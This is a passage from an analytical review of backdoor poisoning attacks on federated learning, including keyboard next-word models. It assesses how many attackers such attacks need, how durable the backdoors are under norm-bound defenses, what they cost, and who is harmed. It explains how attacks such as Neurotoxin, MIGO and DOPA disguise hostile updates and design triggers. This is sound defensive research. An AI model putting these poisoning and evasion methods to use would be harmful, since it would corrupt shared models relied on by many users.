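None of these backdoors was durable by the 50% threshold that other researchers use, because backdoor accuracy was at or above 50% in only one to ten rounds after the attack, depending on the settings. Some of the remaining 20–25% backdoor accuracy may be ordinary error, since a detector without the backdoor would also miss some crimes in the dark, at a rate the paper's tables don't give. The rapid initial decline isn't surprising for a trigger this common. Other agencies also record at night, and their correctly labelled videos would counteract the backdoor.

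### How far these tests are from production

The table gives the setting behind each attack's main durability result. For comparison, Google's keyboard trains with at least 6,500 clients per round, drawn from populations of up to 16.6 million, and Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for attackers to control 0.01% to 0.1% of clients.

| Attack | Clients per round (total) | Hostile share during the attack | Length of attack | Defense | Backdoor accuracy afterwards |
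|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | 10 (100) | 2% of updates | 100 of 500 rounds | Norm bound | About 60% after 1,500 rounds |
| Chameleon | 10 (100) | 10% of updates | 230 rounds | Norm bound | Above 50% for 1,106 rounds |
| SPA | 10 (100) | 3% of clients | 100 rounds | None | Above 90% for 900 rounds |
| EDBA | 10 (200) | Not given | 400 rounds | FLAME | Stable for over 1,000 rounds |
| STAIN-FL | 4 (4) | 25% of clients | About 30 rounds | None | At least 50% in 10 rounds or fewer |

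Even the 2% for Anticipate is 20 times the higher of the two limits. Such slow fading would help an attacker who seldom takes part. But most of these experiments measured how long a backdoor lasts after dozens of hostile updates. An attacker at the proposed limits would first have to plant the backdoor with far fewer updates, or with far more diluted ones.

### The same attacks under equal conditions

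Each of these attacks performed best in its own paper's comparisons, so at least some of the rankings must depend on the set-up. Neurotoxin's results vary most. Its developers found that it outlasted the plain attack on most tasks, but in the Chameleon paper's test on CIFAR-100 bicycles, it lasted 112 rounds and the plain attack lasted 133. Papers also define Neurotoxin differently. Its published algorithm lets the attacker change all but the top few percent of weights, whereas STAIN-FL's version allows changes only to the bottom 5% to 25%.

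*BackFed* attempts to settle such questions by comparing 14 attacks and 17 defenses under one set of conditions. In the main experiments, 10% of the clients were hostile and the server picked clients at random. The attack began once the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. CIFAR-10 had 100 clients, with 10 selected per round. FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, had 3,550, with 30 selected per round. The table gives average backdoor accuracy over the last 30 rounds of the attack, followed by the backdoor's lifespan in rounds.

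| Dataset | Backdoor | Plain averaging | Norm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Edge-case | 46.6%, 0 | 46.8%, 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed pattern | 58.2%, 263 | 48.9%, 127 |
| FEMNIST | Edge-case | 91.6%, 198 | 93.8%, 184 |
| FEMNIST | Fixed pattern | 65.2%, 48 | 66.9%, 51 |

The edge-case backdoor has a lifespan of zero on CIFAR-10 because it was already below the threshold when the attacker left, not because it vanished afterward. Even at its peak, it had barely reached 50%. The paper concludes that edge-case backdoors generally persist longer than fixed patterns, but the table supports this only for handwriting. Even there, the fixed pattern lasted longer under three of the other defenses.

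The norm bound's failure against edge cases supports Wang and colleagues, at least for attackers who take part this often. On FEMNIST, an average round had three hostile clients. A tighter bound might have done better, but the paper gives the bound's size only in its code. The bound was tight enough to stop model replacement, in which all the hostile clients attacked together in a single round with scaled updates. Backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then 99.4% with plain averaging and zero with the norm bound. Lycklama and colleagues had found the same contrast between single-round and repeated attacks.

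Without a bound, an attacker needs no special technique to make a backdoor last. In tests on Reddit text and tweets, hostile clients used model replacement for 200 rounds. Backdoor accuracy then stayed above 95% through 200 rounds of honest training.

In the benchmark, the results of both Neurotoxin and Chameleon depended on whether the hostile clients all had the same training data or each had their own. The proposed explanation is that clients with different data push the model in different directions and choose different weights to avoid. Together they would then change more of the weights that honest clients use, so honest training would erase the backdoor more easily.

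The benchmark's standard setting gives each hostile client different data, on the grounds that the attacker controls these clients. But one attacker who controls many phones could copy the same data to all of them, so different data would make more sense for separate people who each poison their own phone. Hostile clients would also avoid the same weights if they all chose them from the last global update, as Neurotoxin's algorithm requires. The benchmark's version of Neurotoxin presumably uses each client's own data instead.

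Durability also depended on the server learning rate, η. At η = 0.1, the fixed-pattern backdoor took longer to plant than at a high rate, but it lasted longer. Because a backdoor's lifespan depends partly on the operator's settings, lifespans from papers with different settings aren't comparable.

The benchmark's developers also found faults in other researchers' code, besides Neurotoxin's use of the same data for training and testing:

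- **Misplaced triggers.** Most attacks add the trigger after the software has rescaled the image's pixel values. A real attacker has to add it to the image before that step.
- **Impossible pixel values.** A3FL's code allows values from −2 to 2, when the valid range is 0 to 1. The attack became much less effective after a correction, although it still reached 97% on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging.
- **A weakened defense.** The code for 3DFed, an attack designed to evade detection, miscalculates distances in DeepSight, one of the defenses it competes against. This makes DeepSight much worse at spotting hostile updates.

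Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built FLPoison, another benchmark that covers some of the same attacks. It runs 15 attacks, including edge-case backdoors and Neurotoxin but not Chameleon, against 17 defenses on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, for a total of 2,040 combinations of attack, defense and training conditions. It is less suited to studying durability because it measures ordinary accuracy and backdoor accuracy but not lifespan, which Neurotoxin was meant to improve. All clients also take part in every round, so an attacker never has to wait for the server to pick it.

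Tests under common settings can show whether a published effect survives a change of assumptions. One example is the *distributed backdoor attack*, in which each hostile client trains on one piece of a larger trigger. Its inventors reported that it beat a single shared trigger, but they assumed that the server would pick all the attackers at the same time. With random selection, *BackFed* found it weaker than a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10 and ineffective on FEMNIST, where backdoor accuracy was 0.2%.

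These benchmarks can't show whether any attack works when only 0.01% to 0.1% of clients are hostile. The CIFAR-10 tests have 100 clients, so a single attacker is 1% of them. The Reddit data in BackFed would allow a more realistic test because they come from 83,293 users, and 0.01% of those is about eight attackers. With 100 clients per round, those eight would send about two updates in total during a 200-round attack. In BackFed's own test, 10% of clients were hostile, and they sent about 2,000 updates.

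## How many attackers the attacks need

Papers on backdoors often say that a few attackers are enough, but they count attackers in different ways. "One client" can mean one in 100 or one in ten million, and hostile clients that sent 0.05% of all updates in a test can have sent 1% of the updates while the attack lasted. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker could realistically control 0.01% to 0.1% of clients. Whether the published attacks would work at that level depends mainly on how much of one hostile update's effect remains when the attacker sends the next.

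### Four ways to count

Suppose an attacker controls 10 of 1,000 clients and attacks for 100 of 1,000 rounds, and the server picks ten clients per round. The attacker then controls 1% of clients and sends about 1% of the updates during the attack, or about 0.1% of the updates over the whole run. The number of clients the attacker controls largely determines how hard the attack is, because the attacker has to break into each one. The share of all clients, M, determines the attacker's average share of updates during the attack if the server picks clients at random. The share of updates over the whole run is the least informative figure, since another 1,000 rounds of honest training would halve it without making the attack any harder.

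Wang and colleagues write that edge-case attacks succeed as long as 0.5% to 1% of users are hostile. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.5% of the 200 clients is one client. On Google's keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 0.5% would be five million phones.

In their main tests of defenses, an attacker took part in every tenth round. With ten clients per round, that is 1% of the updates. They also varied the frequency from an attack in every round to one in every 100 rounds, or 0.1% of the updates. They report that rarer attacks planted the backdoor more slowly, but that even a very infrequent attacker succeeded if training went on long enough. This would be important evidence against the skeptics if it held under a norm bound, but in the text they don't give the backdoor accuracy for the lowest frequency or say whether the server used a defense.

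The attacker may also have had more influence than its share of updates, because Wang and colleagues weight each update by the client's number of training examples. The average CIFAR-10 client had 250 images, while the rotated Southwest photos alone numbered 784. If the attacker trained on all of them, its update would have about a quarter of the weight in a round of ten clients, rather than a tenth.

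In one Neurotoxin test, Zhang and colleagues report that hostile clients sent 0.05% of the updates over the whole run, or 150 of 300,000. The server picked 100 clients per round, and one of them was hostile in each of 150 consecutive rounds, so the share during the attack was 1%. Neurotoxin's backdoor then lasted 154 rounds, against 56 for the plain attack. In an earlier test of the same trigger, with ten clients per round and 100 rounds of attack, the backdoor lasted 173 rounds with Neurotoxin and 108 with the plain attack. Neurotoxin's backdoor therefore lasted almost as long when the server diluted each hostile update ten times as much, though the longer attack must have helped.

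An attacker who controls 1% of all clients could not reliably keep to that schedule. They would average one client per round of 100, but would have none in 37% of rounds. To have an even chance of appearing in all 150 rounds, they would need about 5% of clients. Missing some rounds probably wouldn't matter much, though, since other rounds would include two or three hostile clients.

### How often the server picks an attacker

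If the server picks n clients at random from a large population, the chance that a round includes at least one hostile client is

1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

which is close to M · n when that product is small. The table gives the average number of rounds from one such round to the next. Its last row corresponds to Google's keyboard.

| Clients per round | M = 0.01% | M = 0.1% | M = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 334 | 34 | 3.8 |
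| 100 | 100 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6,500 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If an attacker controls 0.01% of clients and each round uses 100 clients, the attacker takes part in about one round in 100. The shortest Neurotoxin attack took 40 consecutive rounds, and the chance of taking part in every round of a given run of 40 is about 1 in 10^80. Even with 1% of clients, the chance is about 1 in 80 million. The waits between appearances also vary, and when they average 100 rounds, about one in seven is longer than 200.

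Experiments by Lycklama and colleagues suggest roughly how long an attacker with so few clients would need. Under their norm bound, the backdoor on rare digits took about 75 rounds to reach 50% accuracy, with one hostile client among the 30 in every round. To take part 75 times, an attacker with 0.01% of clients would need about 25,000 rounds, and one with 0.1% would need about 2,500. The photo task took 500 rounds with 40 clients each, so the same attackers would need about 125,000 and 12,500 rounds. Having more clients per round wouldn't change these totals, because the attacker would take part more often but have less influence each time. For comparison, Google has reported training its keyboard models for 530 to 3,600 rounds. These estimates assume that the attacker's changes don't fade between the rounds it joins.

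An attacker could improve these odds by keeping hijacked phones always ready to train. If ordinary phones are ready only a tenth of the time, hijacked phones making up 0.01% of clients could supply nearly 0.1% of the updates, unless a timer like Google's limits how often they take part.

### Do small contributions add up?

Under a norm bound, a backdoor can build up only if what the attacker adds in one round lasts until the attacker next participates. Much of the dispute between the skeptics and their critics is about whether this condition holds.

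The toy model of norm bounds makes it more precise. Honest training undoes a fraction c of the attacker's progress per round. If each appearance moves the model a distance a towards the backdoor, and appearances are g rounds apart, the distance just after an appearance levels off at

a / (1 − (1 − c)^g)

Suppose honest training undoes 1% of a backdoor's remaining effect each round. An attacker who appears every ten rounds can build up to about ten times the effect of a single appearance. With 100 rounds between appearances, the accumulated effect never exceeds 1.6 times that of a single appearance, and with 333 rounds the attacker almost starts over each time.

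If c is small enough that most of each contribution remains when the next one arrives, the formula simplifies to roughly M · B / c, where B is the norm bound. In the earlier example, the bound is 3 and the backdoor needs a distance of 2. With 0.01% of clients, the attacker succeeds only if honest training undoes less than 0.015% of the attacker's progress per round, which means at least half of it must remain after about 4,600 rounds. With 0.1% of clients, at least half must remain after about 460 rounds. In this model, the plain attack on Reddit faded at roughly 6% per round, which halves the distance in 11 rounds.

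We can't use published lifespans to determine whether real backdoors meet this condition, because studies measure them only once a backdoor works. A single bounded update may leave backdoor accuracy at zero, in which case its lifespan would be zero even if its effect on the weights never faded. A partly formed backdoor may also fade faster or slower than a working one.

A better test would put one bounded update into a clean model and track both the accuracy and the error on the attacker's examples until the attacker's next turn. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who skipped every second round, but that left only one honest round between attacks.

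### Fading between appearances

Neves (2025), *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, comes closer to such a test. Its attack, MIGO, is designed to make hostile updates hard to tell from honest ones. The hostile client trains on a mixture of correct and mislabelled examples, then pulls its model back to within a set distance of the global one before sending the update. The backdoor builds up over many rounds.

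In the most demanding test, on CIFAR-10, the attacker controlled one of 1,000 clients (0.1%). The server picked ten clients at random per round, and the attack lasted 1,000 rounds. Backdoor accuracy rose a little whenever the hostile client took part and fell slightly while only honest clients trained, so most of each gain apparently lasted until the hostile client was picked again. By the end, backdoor accuracy was between 79% and 97% for three backdoors, including the one on Southwest planes.

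The attacker was somewhat lucky, because one client in 1,000 should take part about ten times in 1,000 rounds, but this one took part around 15 times, which happens in only about 8% of runs. Neves also removed all dogs from the honest clients' data and had the attacker label dogs as cats. A model trained without dogs tends to do that anyway, so this backdoor, one of three, was partly there from the start.

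The more serious limitation is that the server used no defense. Without a norm bound, a model poisoner could also use model replacement. MIGO restricts the length of its own updates, so a moderate norm bound might not have changed the result much, but this run didn't test that. In the tests that did include defenses, such as norm clipping, three of the ten clients in every round were hostile, which is 300 times the share in the test with one hostile client in 1,000.

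Neves also measured how backdoors faded after 300 rounds in which a random 1% of clients were hostile, again with no defense. The table gives backdoor accuracy in percent for the rare-input backdoors.

| Task | Rare input | Highest | 100 rounds after the attack | 300 rounds | 600 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Southwest planes | 99.0 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 90.8 |
| Digits | Swedish 7s | 83.0 | 45.4 | 27.4 | 24.0 |
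| Digits and letters | Swedish 7s | 100.0 | 30.8 | 14.2 | 17.6 |
| Next word (Reddit) | A sentence about Athens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The CIFAR-10 backdoor, the type used in Neves's test with one malicious client in 1,000, faded far more slowly than the others. On Reddit, the task most like a phone keyboard, backdoor accuracy was zero after 100 rounds. An attacker with 0.01% of clients would wait that long on average between selections if each round used 100 clients. The weights may still have held some trace of the backdoor, but the zero accuracy makes it doubtful that Neves's result would carry over to text.

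Neves calls it realistic for 1% of clients to be attackers in most deployments and cites Shejwalkar and colleagues, although that share is well above the limits Shejwalkar and colleagues give. Zhang and colleagues also cite them for a share well above those limits.

### Small attackers under a norm bound

*DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests a "single client" attack against twelve defenses, including a norm bound. That client is one of 100 in the experiments. The server picked ten clients per round and the attack lasted 50 rounds, so the attacker could expect to take part about five times, supplying 1% of the updates during the attack and waiting only ten rounds on average between turns.

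The DOPA attacker makes several copies of the current model and trains each slightly differently to imitate the variety among honest clients. It then searches for a small patch of pixels that pushes the predictions of all the copies towards the target class, and trains the hostile client's model on images with that patch. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy just after the attack was 100% under a norm bound of 1 and 91% under a bound of 0.1. Under some defenses, backdoor accuracy stayed close to 100% for 2,000 rounds.

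Much of this success on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the patch itself rather than from poisoning. When Qin and colleagues put the patch on images for a model that had never received a hostile update, the model gave the attacker's answer 50% of the time. With a bound of 0.1 and ten equally weighted clients, five appearances can move the model by at most 0.05 in total.

The results on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, are better evidence of a planted backdoor. Backdoor accuracy there was 90% with norm clipping but 0.9% with Krum, which suggests that the patch had very little effect without the hostile updates. Attackers who appear only a few times, with bounded updates, can apparently plant a backdoor if they design the trigger and the gaps between appearances are short. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers are unlikely to appear naturally, so the attacker also has to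 control the input.

Qin and colleagues also ran Neurotoxin for comparison, and the results illustrate the difference between planting a backdoor and making it last. With one hostile client in 100, Neurotoxin's backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 1%, even with no defense. With ten, it reached 64% with no defense but only 3% under a norm bound of 1. Qin and colleagues say that Neurotoxin did better with a longer attack.

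Larger populations appear in Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*. They simulated 5,600 clients with tweets and 3,400 with handwriting, of whom 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% were hostile. In each round, 1% of clients took part. At the 0.1% level, the attacker had about five clients on the first task and four on the second, so one of them appeared every 20 to 25 rounds on average. (The paper gives 0.5% of the 3,400 clients as seven, but it should be 17.)

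In the CollaPois attack, the attacker trains one backdoored model in advance and gives it to all the hostile clients. Each sends an update that points from the current global model toward the backdoored one. These updates all point the same way, while updates from honest clients with very different data point in different directions and partly cancel out. The triggers were artificial, either a subtle warping of each image or a fixed term added to the text.

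Lai and colleagues report that attackers making up 0.5% of clients were enough to backdoor 15% of honest clients, with a success rate above 70%. They argue, reasonably, that an average over all clients can hide serious harm to a few. But they choose the worst-hit clients using a score that includes the attack's success on those clients, so the results for that group are bound to look high.

Another problem is that their formula for success counts every test example that the model assigns to the attacker's class, apparently including examples that belong there anyway. Tweets have only two classes, so a model with no backdoor would then score around 50% on average, and close to 100% for clients whose tweets nearly all belong to the attacker's class. Many clients would be like that in the experiments with the most uneven data, so it is hard to say how much of the reported success on tweets comes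 from the attack.

The handwriting task has more classes, so this matters less there. With 0.1% of clients hostile, a norm bound or differential privacy kept the attack's success rate to 4.55%, though ordinary accuracy also fell by about 24%. This is one of the few results for such a small share of attackers under a norm bound.

Lai and colleagues also derive a minimum number of attackers. They require the combined push of the hostile updates to be at least as strong as the honest clients' combined push in the opposite direction. An honest client whose update makes an angle β with that opposite direction contributes cos β. With N clients in total, they conclude that the number of attackers must be at least

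N · (2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the angles in radians, and each hostile client multiplies its update by a random factor between a and b. The more the honest clients disagree, the larger the angles and the fewer attackers the formula requires.

However, the derivation replaces cos β with 1 − β²/2, which is accurate only for small angles. If every angle is 81°, this approximation is zero, so the formula gives zero as the number of attackers needed. The true cosine is 0.16, and with a = 0.9 and b = 1, as in the experiments, the original condition requires about 14% of clients to be attackers. The formula is therefore least reliable when it predicts that very few attackers are enough.

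### Is 1% of clients the minimum?

Wang and colleagues' model poisoners got past a looser norm bound on digits with 0.33% of clients, so Lycklama and colleagues' estimate that an attacker needs more than 1% isn't a safe limit for every norm bound. A better estimate would depend on how long training lasts. In Lycklama and colleagues' 75 rounds on digits, the hostile client supplied one update in 30, or the weight of 2.5 complete rounds. Over 3,600 rounds, the longest of Google's keyboard runs, an attacker would need 0.07% of clients to supply the same weight. Matching the weight supplied in the 500 rounds on photos would take 0.35%. Both figures are below 1%, but they are optimistic for the attacker because they leave out how the updates' effect would fade over a much longer attack.

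The newer attacks need less weight but have other advantages. MIGO's 15 appearances among ten clients add up to the weight of 1.5 full rounds, without a norm bound. DOPA's five add up to half a round, with a trigger that already worked half the time on CIFAR-10. At 0.01% of clients, MIGO would need about 15,000 rounds and DOPA about 5,000, so neither could finish within a 3,600-round run. At 0.1%, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider possible only for data poisoning, MIGO would need 1,500 rounds, DOPA 500, and the rare-digit attack 2,500. An attacker who poisons data on that many phones might have enough time, provided that honest training barely weakens the backdoor over thousands of rounds.

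## Who is harmed, and what an attacker gains

A rare input makes a backdoor easier to plant, but few people will ever trigger it. In the extreme case, no honest user types the trigger phrase, so updates from honest phones don't correct the backdoor, but no honest user sees the insulting output either. Wang and colleagues respond that even infrequent failures matter if they fall on small groups. According to Zhang and colleagues, a durable attack can use common words instead.

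### How many people see it?

If a keyboard handled a billion messages a day, a backdoor on a phrase typed once per million messages would be triggered about 1,000 times a day. With a word found in one message out of 100, that would rise to ten million times a day.

Honest users' phones would partly correct the backdoor even for the rare phrase. Suppose each phone trains on its last 1,000 messages, so that about one phone in 1,000 has the phrase. A round of 6,500 phones, the minimum Google has reported for its keyboard, would include six or seven of them. An attacker with 0.01% of phones would average 0.65 phones per round, but could put 100 copies of the phrase on each. If only the number of copies mattered, the attacker could use a phrase up to ten times as common, which users would type 10,000 times a day. This crude estimate suggests that an attacker who depends on rarity can reach thousands,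 rather than millions, of messages a day on such a keyboard.

Neurotoxin's single-word triggers could reach far more people, though not everyone who types a trigger would see the insult. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, users have to accept two harmless suggestions before the insult appears. If users accept one suggestion in 20, only one use of the trigger in 400 will lead to the insult this way. Ten million uses would then produce 25,000 insults, plus those shown to people who type the middle words themselves. A backdoor whose first suggested word was the harmful one would avoid this reduction.

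The operator would also detect a backdoor with a common trigger sooner. Suppose one in 10,000 people who see the planted word report it, and the operator investigates after ten reports. Either backdoor would then go off about 100,000 times before the operator noticed, which would take about a quarter of an hour with the common word and 100 days with the rare phrase. If the operator needed another day to withdraw the model, the common word would add ten million exposures and the rare phrase 1,000. The common word therefore does most of its damage while the operator is responding, but the rare phrase may go unnoticed until a new release replaces the model.

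Untargeted attacks can affect every user, which is partly why Shejwalkar and colleagues consider them the greater threat. Under norm bounding, realistic attackers reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point. If the imaginary keyboard made one prediction per message, that loss would mean ten million more wrong suggestions a day, as many as the common-word backdoor could affect. But most of those mistakes would only make the user type an extra keystroke or two, so an untargeted attack may do less harm than a backdoor even if it affects more messages.

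### Small groups and named people

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that edge-case backdoors are unlikely to cause frequent failures or affect many users. They worry that the failures would disproportionately affect small groups, for example if a model misclassified handwriting styles uncommon in the United States or photographs of particular ethnic groups. They cite reports of neural networks attaching racist labels to people from minorities, and concerns about how self-driving cars handle unusual situations. These examples concern ordinary model failures, so they show how serious an error on a rare input can be, but not that attackers have caused any.

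The average rate of exposure can hide this kind of harm. A thousand insults a day might reach a thousand unrelated people once each, or they might reach a community of 10,000 people who each type the name of their group every ten days and so see the insult about three times a month. However, the same people would supply the correct completions during training, and the attacker would need to outweigh them. In a system of ten million phones, they would own 0.1%, which is as many as Shejwalkar and colleagues think a data poisoner could control.

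The victim may also be someone who never types the trigger. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* reviewed court cases about Google's search suggestions. Google argued that the suggestions arose automatically from users' behavior, but judges found it guilty of slander in most of the cases. A backdoor that completed a private person's name with an accusation could do similar harm even if very few people saw it, provided they were neighbors or colleagues. Google's keyboard models have small vocabularies and probably couldn't tell most such names apart, but a model with a larger vocabulary might.

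### What an attack costs

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that hijacking many phones is too expensive to be worth it. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and remove the operating system's restrictions, rent a network of hijacked devices, or build one by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade antimalware services and Android's own checks, and perhaps pay skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks changed. A team with that much access could make money from bank fraud, advertising fraud or ransomware instead.

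They add that the team could mimic the effect of a poisoned model by changing how apps behave on the hijacked phones. This is a poor substitute because it affects only those phones, while a backdoor in the shared model affects everyone who uses it. The argument about fraud is stronger, at least for criminals who want money. But the same phones could be used for both fraud and poisoning, so a criminal who already controls them would mainly have to pay for the extra engineering.

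The cost argument is also about much larger attacks than most backdoor researchers have in mind. At $25 each, the 250 million phones in the Gboard example from Shejwalkar and colleagues would cost $6.25 billion. Chen and colleagues likewise call such large attacker budgets economically implausible, though they treat 1% to 10% as realistic. The table gives the cost of buying enough phones for smaller shares. Its first two rows use the smallest and largest populations Google has reported for training individual keyboard models.

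| Devices in the population | 0.01% hostile | 0.1% hostile | 1% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | $2,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 16.6 million | $41,500 | $415,000 | $4.15 million |
| 1 billion | $2.5 million | $25 million | $250 million |

These figures leave out labor, electricity and internet connections, and the phones would have to qualify for training. Even so, many companies could afford an attack on a model for a less widely used language. The main obstacle there may be that such small shares are not enough to plant a backdoor.

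The attack is even cheaper without a norm bound. In a simulation with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed eight malicious participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy by model replacement. Eight phones would cost $200. Data poisoning required 400 participants by one figure in their paper and 2,000 (2.5%) by another. The skeptics' argument about cost therefore depends on their argument about norm bounds.

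### Commercial and political attackers

Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical company, EvilCorporation, that installs altered firmware on its employees' phones so that keyboards complete a competitor's name with "steals from customers". The company already owns the phones, so it doesn't have to buy or hijack any. With 10,000 phones, it would control 0.06% of a population of 16.6 million. But it would risk lawsuits and would have to trust everyone involved to keep quiet. Honest users who type the competitor's name would also correct the backdoor.

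*Game of Missuggestions* (Wang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) found that promotion companies and criminals increasingly manipulate search engines' autocomplete to advertise terms of their choice. Some providers sell this as a service. So there are people who would pay for a planted suggestion, but they can get one more easily by faking searches, which doesn't require hijacking a phone or getting past a norm bound. A 2018 blog summary of the paper notes that generating fake searches is much easier than creating a collection of highly ranked web pages.

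A political attacker may care more about influence than profit, so the option of committing bank fraud instead is less relevant. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that even one suggested word may change some users' opinion of an event, a person or a brand. The best evidence for this kind of influence comes from *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. People wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that offered biased suggestions, and their own attitudes moved in the direction of the bias. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that warnings didn't prevent the shift.

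A keyboard backdoor would probably have a much weaker effect than suggestions throughout an essay, because it would supply only a word or two after a particular phrase. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Naaman says that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. But if one exposure in 1,000 changed a vote, the attacker would need 20 million exposures there. A candidate's name might be a common enough trigger to reach that number during a campaign, but honest users would then type it constantly too.

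The argument that poisoning isn't worth the effort is weakest against someone who only poisons data. This attacker doesn't need to break into the operating system, hide malicious code or keep up with changes to the app. They also can't use the phones to steal passwords, so they aren't giving up a more profitable crime. They could ask supporters to type a slogan on their own phones. An operator would struggle to tell this from a phrase that had become popular on its own, which a keyboard is supposed to learn.

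### When the attacker controls the trigger

Some attackers can avoid the trade-off between rarity and reach. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a trigger can be something that only the attacker has, such as an unusual hat or pair of glasses. Honest clients have no pictures of it, so they can't correct the backdoor, but the attacker can trigger it at will. For example, a burglar could benefit from a backdoor that makes a security camera ignore anyone in a certain hat, even if he is the only person who wears it.

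The same approach could work for large audiences. An attacker could plant a completion for a new slogan before anyone types it, then start advertising the slogan once the operator releases the model. The phrase would be rare during training but common afterwards. Honest phones would soon supply better completions, but these would reach users only with the next release. The attacker would have to time the campaign well, and the slogan's words would need to be in the model's vocabulary.

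An advertisement that cars mistake for a stop sign is more dangerous, because the attacker can choose where and when it appears, and one sudden stop on a motorway could kill someone. This is the strongest argument that rare-input backdoors matter, but it applies to fewer systems than the keyboard examples, because the attacker needs both a federated model that makes consequential decisions and a way to show it the trigger.

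### The cost of stricter defenses

The defense can also harm honest users. To test this, Wang and colleagues divided the photographs of Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest clients. Krum never chose an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one, but only when several honest clients with Southwest photos took part in the same round. If each round picked ten of 200 clients at random, two or more of the honest clients with Southwest photos would take part together in only about 8% of rounds.

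Adding more noise to the averaged model similarly reduced accuracy more on Southwest planes than on ordinary CIFAR-10 planes. This is a drawback of the defense, since the backdoor targeted Southwest planes.

Wang and colleagues also measured how evenly a model serves its clients. They call a model perfectly fair if it is equally accurate on every client's data, a standard known as *accuracy parity*. Their measure of how close a model comes to this is the *AP ratio*:

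AP ratio = p_min / p_max

Here p_min is the model's lowest accuracy on any one client's data, and p_max is its highest. If these are 45% and 90%, the ratio p_min/p_max is 0.5. The ratio is 1 when accuracy is the same for every client, and 0 when the model gets all of one client's data wrong.

In this test, 90 clients each held an equal share of CIFAR-10 and took part in every round. For 50 rounds, the attacker labelled photos of Southwest planes as trucks. One honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photos of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept the backdoor out, but it also rejected this honest client, so the model did badly on WOW planes and the AP ratio was poor. Without a defense, the ratio was better but the backdoor got in.

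The WOW client was an extreme case. An even split of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives each client about 556, so more than half of this client's photos showed planes from a single airline. Krum is also an extreme defense, and a server can't combine it with secure aggregation.

The AP ratio captures only part of the harm. The undefended model scored as fairer despite its backdoor because the ratio counts only errors on the clients' own data. If another honest client had held many Southwest photos, the undefended model might have scored badly too. The ratio also doesn't depend on overall accuracy, so a model that was right only 20% of the time for every client would get a perfect score.

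These experiments show that a server can't safely treat unusual updates as hostile. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how norm bounding affects fairness. Norm bounding shortens an unusual update instead of rejecting it, so a client with rare data keeps some influence. The result on noise matters more for a system like Gboard, where the server adds a lot of noise for privacy. Users with unusual inputs may already be getting a less accurate model there, even without an attack.

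### Has anyone done this?

There appears to be no public record of a backdoor attack on a deployed federated system. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their method was simple enough for attackers to have already discovered and used it. That is possible, but they gave no evidence that anyone had.

The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence against an attack when the attack would be harder to notice. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an attacker has planted a backdoor in a popular keyboard. If a common word triggered the backdoor and it had a 90% chance of becoming public, the absence of any report should lower the estimate to about 1%. The estimate should fall only to 9.5% if the trigger were a rare phrase and the chance of the backdoor becoming public were 5%.

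A rare-phrase backdoor might well stay hidden. Users who saw a strange suggestion would probably dismiss it as one of the keyboard's ordinary mistakes, and an operator who investigated would have to work out whether the model had learned it from an attacker or from many honest users.

The market for manipulated search suggestions provides somewhat better evidence for the skeptics. Providers offered that service, and researchers found and studied it. If a comparable business sold backdoors in federated models, someone would probably have found traces of it by now. A single attacker who wanted one backdoor for private use would leave much less evidence.
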